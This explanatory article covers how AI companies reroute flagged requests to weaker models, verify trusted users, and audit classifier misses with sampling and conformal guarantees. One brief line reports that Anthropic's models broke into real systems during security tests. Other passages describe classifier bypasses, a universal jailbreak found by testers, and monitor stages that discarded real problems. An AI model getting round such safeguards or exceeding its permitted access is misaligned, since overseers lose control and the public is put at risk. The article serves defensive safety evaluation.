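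Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, not to misuse in general. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities, and that the classifier only recognizes the request and reroutes it. Asking in a different way might still work.

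*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of the US government's technical assessment. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found both the old and new versions of the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", so the assessment doesn't show how much the new classifier improved them.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

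- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of the harms that its cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Outsiders need such a list to judge whether the classifiers missed a request that was answered or the company had decided to allow it.

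### Fewer fallbacks, unknown misses

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5's refusal to discuss biology became a running joke and that some users had sessions stop mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, fallbacks to another model on biology requests fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, by then to Opus 5.

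The reduction suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate. Suppose the old version rerouted 100,000 biology requests and the new one reroutes 15,000, so Fable 5 now answers the other 85,000. Fallbacks drop by 85% whether none of those 85,000 requests are harmful or 85 are. Discarding 85% of the old classifier's flags at random would produce the same drop.

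User complaints don't reveal the risky requests that safeguards miss, because someone who gets help with a weapon won't complain, while a doctor who gets a weaker answer may. User feedback therefore pushes a company to loosen its safeguards, and the pressure to tighten them has to come from red-teaming, misuse investigations or reports like Amazon's. Fable 5's history fits this pattern. A reported bypass led to the stricter classifier in July, and the later changes mostly responded to false alarms.

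The figures for Fable 5.1 are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says that its new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, but elsewhere the same announcement gives 60% as the drop in all interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The second measure also includes correct flags. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1, unlike Fable 5, to look for vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them. Flagging a request to find vulnerabilities was therefore correct under the old policy but is a false positive under the new one, even if the classifier gives the request the same score.

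Users can also change their behavior. A security researcher who expects to be rerouted may choose another model from the start, which reduces the number of fallbacks even if the classifier hasn't improved. To separate these causes, a developer would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and judge the results by the same policy.

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It probably reroutes requests much as its predecessors do. The table shows where flagged requests go in three cases: at the June launch, under the rules Anthropic later published for Fable 5 and 5.1, and under its published rules for Opus 5.5.

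| Subject of the request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 and 5.1 in the fall | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | Hidden limits, then Opus 4.8 | An Opus model | Opus 5 |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model | No answer |

A suitable fallback model must be useful to ordinary users but not capable enough to be dangerous. Opus 5 meets this test for biology, and Anthropic doesn't reroute biology requests sent to it. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it a biology classifier similar to Fable 5's and made Opus 5 its fallback. As new models improve, a company that relies on this method has to keep older ones running.

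After a switch, the conversation stays with the fallback model until the user switches back. The original request can then trigger the classifier again, and Anthropic says that editing it before retrying often helps. This helps someone whose harmless question contained a suspicious phrase, but it works just as well for an attacker. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

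Anthropic charges users for requests that its biology, distillation or AI development classifiers stop before Claude starts to answer, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. The company says that this disrupts coordinated attacks and that these classifiers have the lowest false-alarm rates. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point, which suggests that false alarms are more common in that area.

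### Rerouting in Codex

OpenAI had used GPT-5.2 as a similar fallback since February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The model's monitor had the same two tiers as OpenAI's biology monitor, a topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company used the monitor's results to route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

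OpenAI's account includes miss rates, which Anthropic's accounts of Fable 5's biology safeguards do not. OpenAI set the first classifier to catch at least 90% of content related to cybersecurity. It tested the reasoning model on a deliberately difficult set of examples labeled by experts, including past misses and borderline cases.

| What the reasoning model checked | Share of risky examples caught | Share of flags that were correct |
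|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On these examples, about three in four flagged answers were false alarms. Rates on ordinary traffic could be quite different, but security professionals are the people most likely to send borderline requests. OpenAI warned at launch that its checks might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its policies and classifiers.

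Testers in one campaign spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the reasoning model failed to flag, and experts confirmed 132 cases. Testers in another spent 1,375 hours and found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak that used a single message in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of them. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch because of these results, partly because it had other safeguards, including action against accounts.

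OpenAI now offers newer models through its API, which lets other companies build on them, and there it relies more on restricting access than on a fallback model. For GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and later requests return an error. The documentation mentions a seven-day period, and customers who dispute the decision can ask support to restore access sooner. Different safeguards apply in Codex.

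A false alarm can therefore do much more harm under OpenAI's system than under Anthropic's. With Fable 5, one person gets a weaker answer, while a whole organization can lose access to OpenAI's API because of one user. If the organization labels each user's traffic with a separate identifier, OpenAI can instead restrict only that user, after warnings and a human review. But looking at activity over time can catch an attacker whose individual requests look harmless.

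### When a stronger model is safer

ChatGPT has routed some requests in the opposite direction, to more capable models. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, even if the user had chosen another model. Reasoning models spend longer on an answer than the faster models they replaced.

The direction of rerouting differs because the harm has a different cause. An attacker who asks for an exploit does more damage with a better answer, whereas a careless answer puts a person thinking about suicide at greater risk. False alarms also have different effects. When the system wrongly treats a conversation as a crisis, the user waits longer for an answer that may well be better, though some people will object to losing the model they chose.

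A single risk score is not enough to decide where to send a request. A request about lethal doses of a medicine might come from a nurse, a person in crisis or a poisoner. The first stage would need to estimate the kind of harm as well as its probability. If it got the kind wrong, it could send a dangerous request to a more helpful model.

### Checking who is asking

Trusted access programs try to supply information about users that the text of a request lacks. A company verifies the identity or work of a person or organization, then relaxes some safeguards for them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, any logged-in user could at first use its advanced cybersecurity abilities, but frequent users had to verify their identity to keep access. Approved users could do work such as testing a client's defenses or analyzing malware.

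OpenAI's current program has separate levels of approval. The first, Daybreak Blue, applies only to a named person or service, project, model and product. The second, Daybreak Red, is required for access to more specialized models. Anthropic has one verification program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Both can give users access to a version of Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions. Anthropic also adjusts the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 using what it calls "account trust signals", so the same request may get a different response depending on who sends it.

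These programs reduce false alarms for the people most affected by them and let the company keep strict settings for everyone else. They are less helpful to students and independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them. Verification also doesn't prove what someone intends to do, and OpenAI still monitors approved users and can remove them. Attackers may also steal an approved account. Anthropic has found misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for unusual activity.

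### Flags that go to the customer's own staff

Anthropic began storing all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for such activity, since a careful attacker can divide a task among many sessions and accounts. Many banks, law firms and other regulated businesses found this difficult to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the alternative that Anthropic announced in September 2026. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system had entered public beta. OpenAI had introduced a similar storage policy a month before Anthropic's announcement, according to The Stack.

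Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The systems send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The classifiers that reroute individual requests keep working as before.

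The customer's staff make a good second stage for some kinds of misuse because they have information that Anthropic lacks. A bank's security team can find out whether an employee had permission to test a system, or whether the employee was on vacation when the requests arrived. The bank's reviewers may also have clearance to read confidential legal or medical material that an outsider could not see.

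Business customers are poor reviewers of flags if they are responsible for the misuse. If the child abuse flags described earlier had gone only to the business customer, an honest company could have stopped the users responsible, but a dishonest one could have ignored the flags or used them to learn what Anthropic detects. Customers may also keep their conclusions to themselves. Anthropic would then know how many flags its systems had raised, but not how many were correct, and would have fewer labeled examples for training its classifiers.

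## Auditing escalation decisions

A company that reviews every flagged request learns what share of its flags are correct, but not how many harmful requests it missed. In the first worked example, reviewers of the 50,900 escalated requests would find 950 harmful ones whether the first stage had let through 50 other harmful requests or 5,000. Trends in the flags are also ambiguous. If the number of harmful flags halves, attackers may have given up, or they may have found a wording that the first stage doesn't flag. To estimate misses, the company has to check some of the requests that the first stage let through.

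### Sampling the requests that got through

The simplest audit checks unflagged requests chosen at random. Suppose a company has 10 million of them, checks 30,000 and finds no harm. If a share p of the unflagged requests is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of a clean sample falls to 5% when the rate of harm p is about 3/n, which is 1 in 10,000 for a sample of 30,000. That rate is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. Across 10 million requests, it amounts to 1,000 misses that a clean audit can't rule out. Those misses would be 5% of all harmful requests if the system stopped 19,000 others over the same period, and two-thirds if it stopped 500.

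The bound falls slowly as the sample grows. Lowering it to 10 misses would require 3 million checks that find no misses, or 100,000 hours of work at two minutes per check.

A more efficient audit takes most of its sample from requests that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be most common if the scores are any good. The auditor then weights each harmful request by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample:

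estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, over the harmful requests found, where πᵢ is the chance that the audit picked request i

In this example, the company escalates anything with a risk above 1%.

| Risk score | Unflagged requests | Checked | Harmful requests found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.01% to 0.3% | 900,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 90 | 180 |
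| Below 0.01% | 9,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 680 missed harmful requests. Without the weights, the 52 harmful requests in the sample of 30,000 would give an estimate of about 17,000. A simple random sample of the same size would have contained only about two harmful requests, too few for a useful estimate.

This method checks the lowest-scoring requests less thoroughly. If reviewing 10,000 of those 9 million requests turns up no harm, there could still be up to 2,700 misses among the 9 million. A simple random sample would have included about 27,000 of these requests and lowered that limit to 1,000. Attackers aim for these low scores, and a single harmful request found in this group would add 900 to the estimate, more than doubling it. The company should therefore keep a good part of its sample for the lowest-scoring requests.

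The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude by sampling different kinds of traffic at different rates. One monitor reads 25% of the exchanges in which the most common coding agents might take an action with real impact. Anthropic also samples 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic, though less consistently. In an estimate of total problems, each one found at the 25% rate would count as four, and each one found at the 0.02% rate as 5,000. thezvi objects that the monitors skip steps in which an agent uses no tools. Weighting can't correct for that, because those steps have no chance of being sampled.

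### When the judge is wrong

Somebody has to label the sample, and with tens of thousands of requests a language model usually does most of it. Let s be the share of harmful requests that this judge recognizes and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly calls harmful. The share it calls harmful is then sp + f(1 − p), which gives

p = (share called harmful − f) / (s − f)

When harm is rare, f has the largest effect on the estimate. A random sample of 30,000 requests from the traffic above would contain about two harmful ones. A judge with an f of 0.1% would also call 30 harmless requests harmful, and the uncorrected estimate would be more than 10,000 misses instead of 680. The formula corrects this only if the developer knows f very precisely. Mistaking an f of 0.11% for 0.10% shifts the estimate by about 1,000 misses. Having people read the 32 requests that the judge called harmful is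 far easier than measuring f that precisely.

Reading those 32 doesn't reveal harm that the judge overlooked. If the judge recognizes only half of harmful requests, the bound from a clean sample doubles, from 1,000 misses to 2,000. The developer can measure s on known harmful requests, but will probably overestimate it, because one classifier has already missed the requests that matter here. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, stronger models mostly missed the same harm as Jev. Self-assessment's 78% has a similar weakness, since another classifier supplied the labels.

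Filtering before human review can cause the same problem. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, a second stage removes common false alarms, and staff then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to thezvi, this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. If it discards real problems at random, staff will still see repeated misbehavior, but they may never see a kind of problem that it consistently discards.

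### Calibration near the threshold, group by group

The auditor can also use the labeled sample to check whether the scores are accurate. As explained earlier, a check with ten equal bins can't detect errors around a threshold of 1 in 7,500. Narrow bins on a logarithmic scale work better, such as 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 2,000. In each bin, the auditor compares the average stated risk with the weighted share of requests that were harmful.

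The comparison has to be made separately for each subject, language and type of user. Suppose a million requests each score 1 in 10,000, just below the threshold, and their true labels are as follows.

| Language | Requests | Harmful | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950,000 | 60 | 1 in 15,800 |
| Swahili | 50,000 | 40 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but the actual risk of the Swahili requests is eight times what the score indicates and six times the threshold, and none of them gets a second check. Averaging the error across languages, weighted by traffic, would hardly reveal this, because the average gap is only 0.007 percentage points. The auditor should report the ratio of actual to stated risk for every group, and the worst ratio as well as the average.

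Scores can also be too high for one group, whose members then face more delays, weaker answers or suspensions. Good overall accuracy can hide this too, as in the tweet experiment described earlier, where deferral widened the gap in false flags for African-American English. An audit should therefore compare both false alarms and misses by group.

Small groups need larger samples than their share of traffic would give them. A random sample of 30,000 from the million requests above would include about 1,500 in Swahili, of which only one or two would be harmful. Oversampling Swahili requests and reweighting the results solves this but requires more labeling. Dividing the data finely can also produce false alarms. With 40 groups and three bins there are 120 comparisons, and about six would look wrong at the usual 5% level even if every score were accurate, so the auditor should confirm a suspicious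 result on fresh data.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control and Learn then Test use a labeled sample to choose a threshold with a guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes both methods for systems that may withhold an answer. For escalation, the loss can be set to 1 if a harmful request is not escalated and 0 if it is. The average loss on harmful requests is then the first stage's miss rate.

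For conformal risk control, the developer takes n harmful requests that played no part in training and scores them. For each possible threshold, the developer counts how many would have gone unescalated, then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next harmful request will be a miss. With 499 harmful requests and a target of 5%, the threshold may miss at most 24 of them. The guarantee is that the next harmful request has at most a 5% chance of going unescalated. This is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that misses more.

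Learn then Test gives a guarantee about the chosen threshold itself. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the miss rate is above α. In one version, the developer starts with the safest threshold, works upward, and stops at the first one for which the test can't reject that hypothesis. The last threshold to pass has a true miss rate of at most α with a probability of at least, say, 95%. Because this guarantee is stronger, an exact test on the same 499 requests allows only 16 misses instead of 24.

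Unlike conformal risk control, Learn then Test doesn't require the loss to rise steadily with the threshold. This matters for measuring a whole cascade because, in Google DeepMind's experiments, error seemed to fall and then rise again as the probe escalated more requests.

The algorithm in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tries 200 evenly spaced candidate thresholds between 0 and 1. The first candidate above zero is about 0.5%, nearly 40 times the threshold of 1 in 7,500, so a developer who escalates at very low risks should space the candidates logarithmically.

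Both methods assume that the audit sample and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. In practice, this means future requests have to resemble the audit sample.

### What the guarantees deliver in practice

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used a conformal threshold to limit how often an email filter acts on legitimate messages. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. In 10,000 emails of which 2% were bad, this would cut false alarms from about 390 to 80 and raise misses from about 12 to 25. That may be a good trade for email, but for weapons requests a developer would limit misses instead. Calibrating the threshold would then require harmful examples, which are much scarcer than legitimate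 ones.

When asked for a score, the models in the experiment gave only 10 or 11 different values, which limits where any method can place a threshold. Bista and colleagues found that with scores this coarse, two standard ways of recalibrating probabilities did not change the decisions at low false-alarm rates.

For agents, the false-alarm guarantee also has to apply to the unit the system escalates, which may be a whole output rather than a single step. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes work by Schirmer and colleagues on a monitor that scores an output step by step and flags the whole output if any step's score crosses the threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, such a monitor would flag 63% of harmless 100-step outputs if the steps were independent. The same paper cites PrefixGuard, a set of monitors tested on four agent benchmarks, as evidence that a monitor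 can rank cases well and still give no usable early alert when false alarms have to be rare.

Small groups often have too few examples to guarantee a low miss rate. Even if a sample of n relevant examples contains no misses, conformal risk control can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so certifying 1% takes at least 99 examples. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applied the method to the fields that an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a target or a credential. Each model had 145 to 531 examples for targets, enough to certify 1%. Where examples were scarcer, the lowest rate the method could certify averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Pooling several kinds of high-risk field brought the limit below 0.5% for every model, but a pooled guarantee covers only the average, so one kind of field can still have a much higher miss rate.

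*Beyond Aggregate Risk* also gives a reason to calibrate on attacks alone. If a safeguard misses half of all attacks, the missed attacks make up 0.5% of traffic when one request in 100 is an attack, but 0.05% when one in 1,000 is. A company that certified missed attacks as a share of all traffic could therefore report a tenfold improvement without changing its safeguard.

Any of these guarantees can fail when traffic changes, even if the calculation was correct. For example, suppose a threshold has a certified miss rate of 5%. If a new type of attack grows to a fifth of all harmful requests and the first stage misses 60% of it, the overall miss rate rises to 16%. Monthly audits would eventually reveal this, provided that the judge recognizes the new attack. Adaptive attackers make the certificate less reliable because it is based on last month's sample, which includes many attackers who failed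 and won't try the same thing again.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which drops the assumption about future requests. The system becomes stricter after a loss and relaxes a little when there is none, which keeps the average loss near a target in the long run, whatever inputs arrive. In escalation, however, the system can react to a miss only if somebody finds it. Controlling the long-run average also offers little protection when a single miss could help somebody make a weapon.

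### Tests that sampling cannot replace

Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attackers, so a developer has to recruit some to test its safeguards. A report that nobody broke the system means little unless it also states how hard they tried, since they may have spent only an afternoon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) details the effort in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, but only four people answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. People who had solved seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last.

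The participants had feedback from an automated grader, which a real attacker would lack. But Anthropic warned that its deployed classifiers might be easier to break, because they were smaller than those in the challenge and set to raise fewer false alarms. It also offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of the deployed system, or about $520 an hour if finding one took 50 hours. The choice of tester also matters. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's later report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

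AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide to testing safeguards against misuse, recommends that a developer first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. The developer then lists the safeguards, including those that keep the others working over time, and documents evidence that they are sufficient. Third parties should gather or assess some of this evidence. Finally, the developer plans regular reassessments and writes a justification that outsiders can criticize. This scheme suits an escalation system well if the developer sets a number in the first step, such as the highest acceptable miss rate for biology requests from attackers who can try 100 times. Without such a number, the developer can call almost any audit result sufficient.

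A second piece of guidance, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, connects the tests to decisions through an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and a model of attackers' behavior converts this into an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards would deter. This conversion is the least reliable step, because nobody has good data on how many would-be attackers give up after, for example, 30 hours of trying. During deployment, a bounty program or continuous testing provides ongoing evidence about risk, so that the developer can respond when evasion gets easier.

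Planted test requests show whether the safeguard is running at all. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about failures in Anthropic's monitoring, proposes sending known violations through a filter at regular intervals and treating any that get through as an alarm. If a first stage normally catches 95 of the 100 requests planted each day and one day catches none, the company knows within hours that something has been switched off. Planted requests are much less useful for measuring the miss rate, because they come from a list of harms the company already knows about.

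Audits also depend on complete logs. For every request, including those the system answered without a second check, the company needs to record the classifier version, the score, the threshold, the model that answered, and the request's chance of being selected for audit. Complaints about Fable 5's hidden limits showed that outside evaluators also need to know when the system reroutes requests.

Outsiders have so far had limited access to such records. For METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. METR expects different terms in future. According to The Next Web, an instance of Claude that reviewed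 the same part of the report could also read internal Slack channels, documents and code, and it called one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports".

Preparing records for an outside review can expose problems. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth security incident, described earlier, while assembling records to share with METR.

### Eleven months without a classifier

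The clearest example of an audit after a failure is the contractor gap mentioned earlier, in which a setting kept Anthropic's biology classifiers from blocking anything in 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the gap in August. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and, according to The Next Web, involved roughly 50,000 contractors. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a less sophisticated attacker.

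The problem was coverage, the share of traffic that a safeguard checks, so better calibration would not have helped. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks will catch 76% of all harmful requests (0.95 × 0.80) if a fifth of them arrive by a route it doesn't cover. Coverage on the contractor platforms was zero, so even a perfect classifier would have stopped no harmful requests there.

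The failures also need different audits and different repairs. An auditor finds poor calibration by comparing scores with labels, and fixes it by retraining the classifier or moving the threshold. All of the sampling described above would have missed the contractor gap if the auditor had drawn the sample from the classifier's own logs, because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. The sample has to come from an independent record, such as the servers' count of answered requests. Comparing that count with the number of requests scored would have shown the gap on the first day, and correcting the setting would have closed it without retraining.

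After learning of the gap, Anthropic had to search all those exchanges for harm. Random sampling would have been nearly useless, because even if 30,000 sampled exchanges had all been clean, there could still have been about 13,300 harmful ones overall. The company instead relied on the Claude Sonnet 5 scan described earlier, which left staff with 62 transcripts to read, not counting those from its own teams and red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible dual uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

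This is fairly reassuring about crude misuse but less so about skilled attackers. If Sonnet 5 was given only the users' messages, it may have missed attacks like those Cunningham and colleagues described, which often become visible only in the answer. The red-teaming transcripts offered a way to test this. If Anthropic knows how many contained harmful requests about biology, the share of those that Sonnet 5 flagged would estimate its catch rate.

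Those transcripts were also the best place for an attacker to hide, since an attacker could probably have got in by taking a red-teaming job at a vendor, according to The Next Web. Staff read only 30 randomly chosen transcripts of the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged. By the same reasoning as for the 30,000 requests, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been real misuse. Reading all of them would have taken a few days and removed that doubt.

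The gap also led Anthropic to revise a published risk rating. Its February 2026 report had rated the risk from its models very low without considering the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk, and its August report changed that rating to low. Anthropic separately raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low because its models had broken into real systems during security tests. An audit based on a list of known routes will miss any route not on the list, so the auditor should also ask who else can reach the model and how.

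Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. One had already occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026, the company confirmed that a few contractors had used a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, running without biology classifiers that could block anything. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip and closed it the same day.
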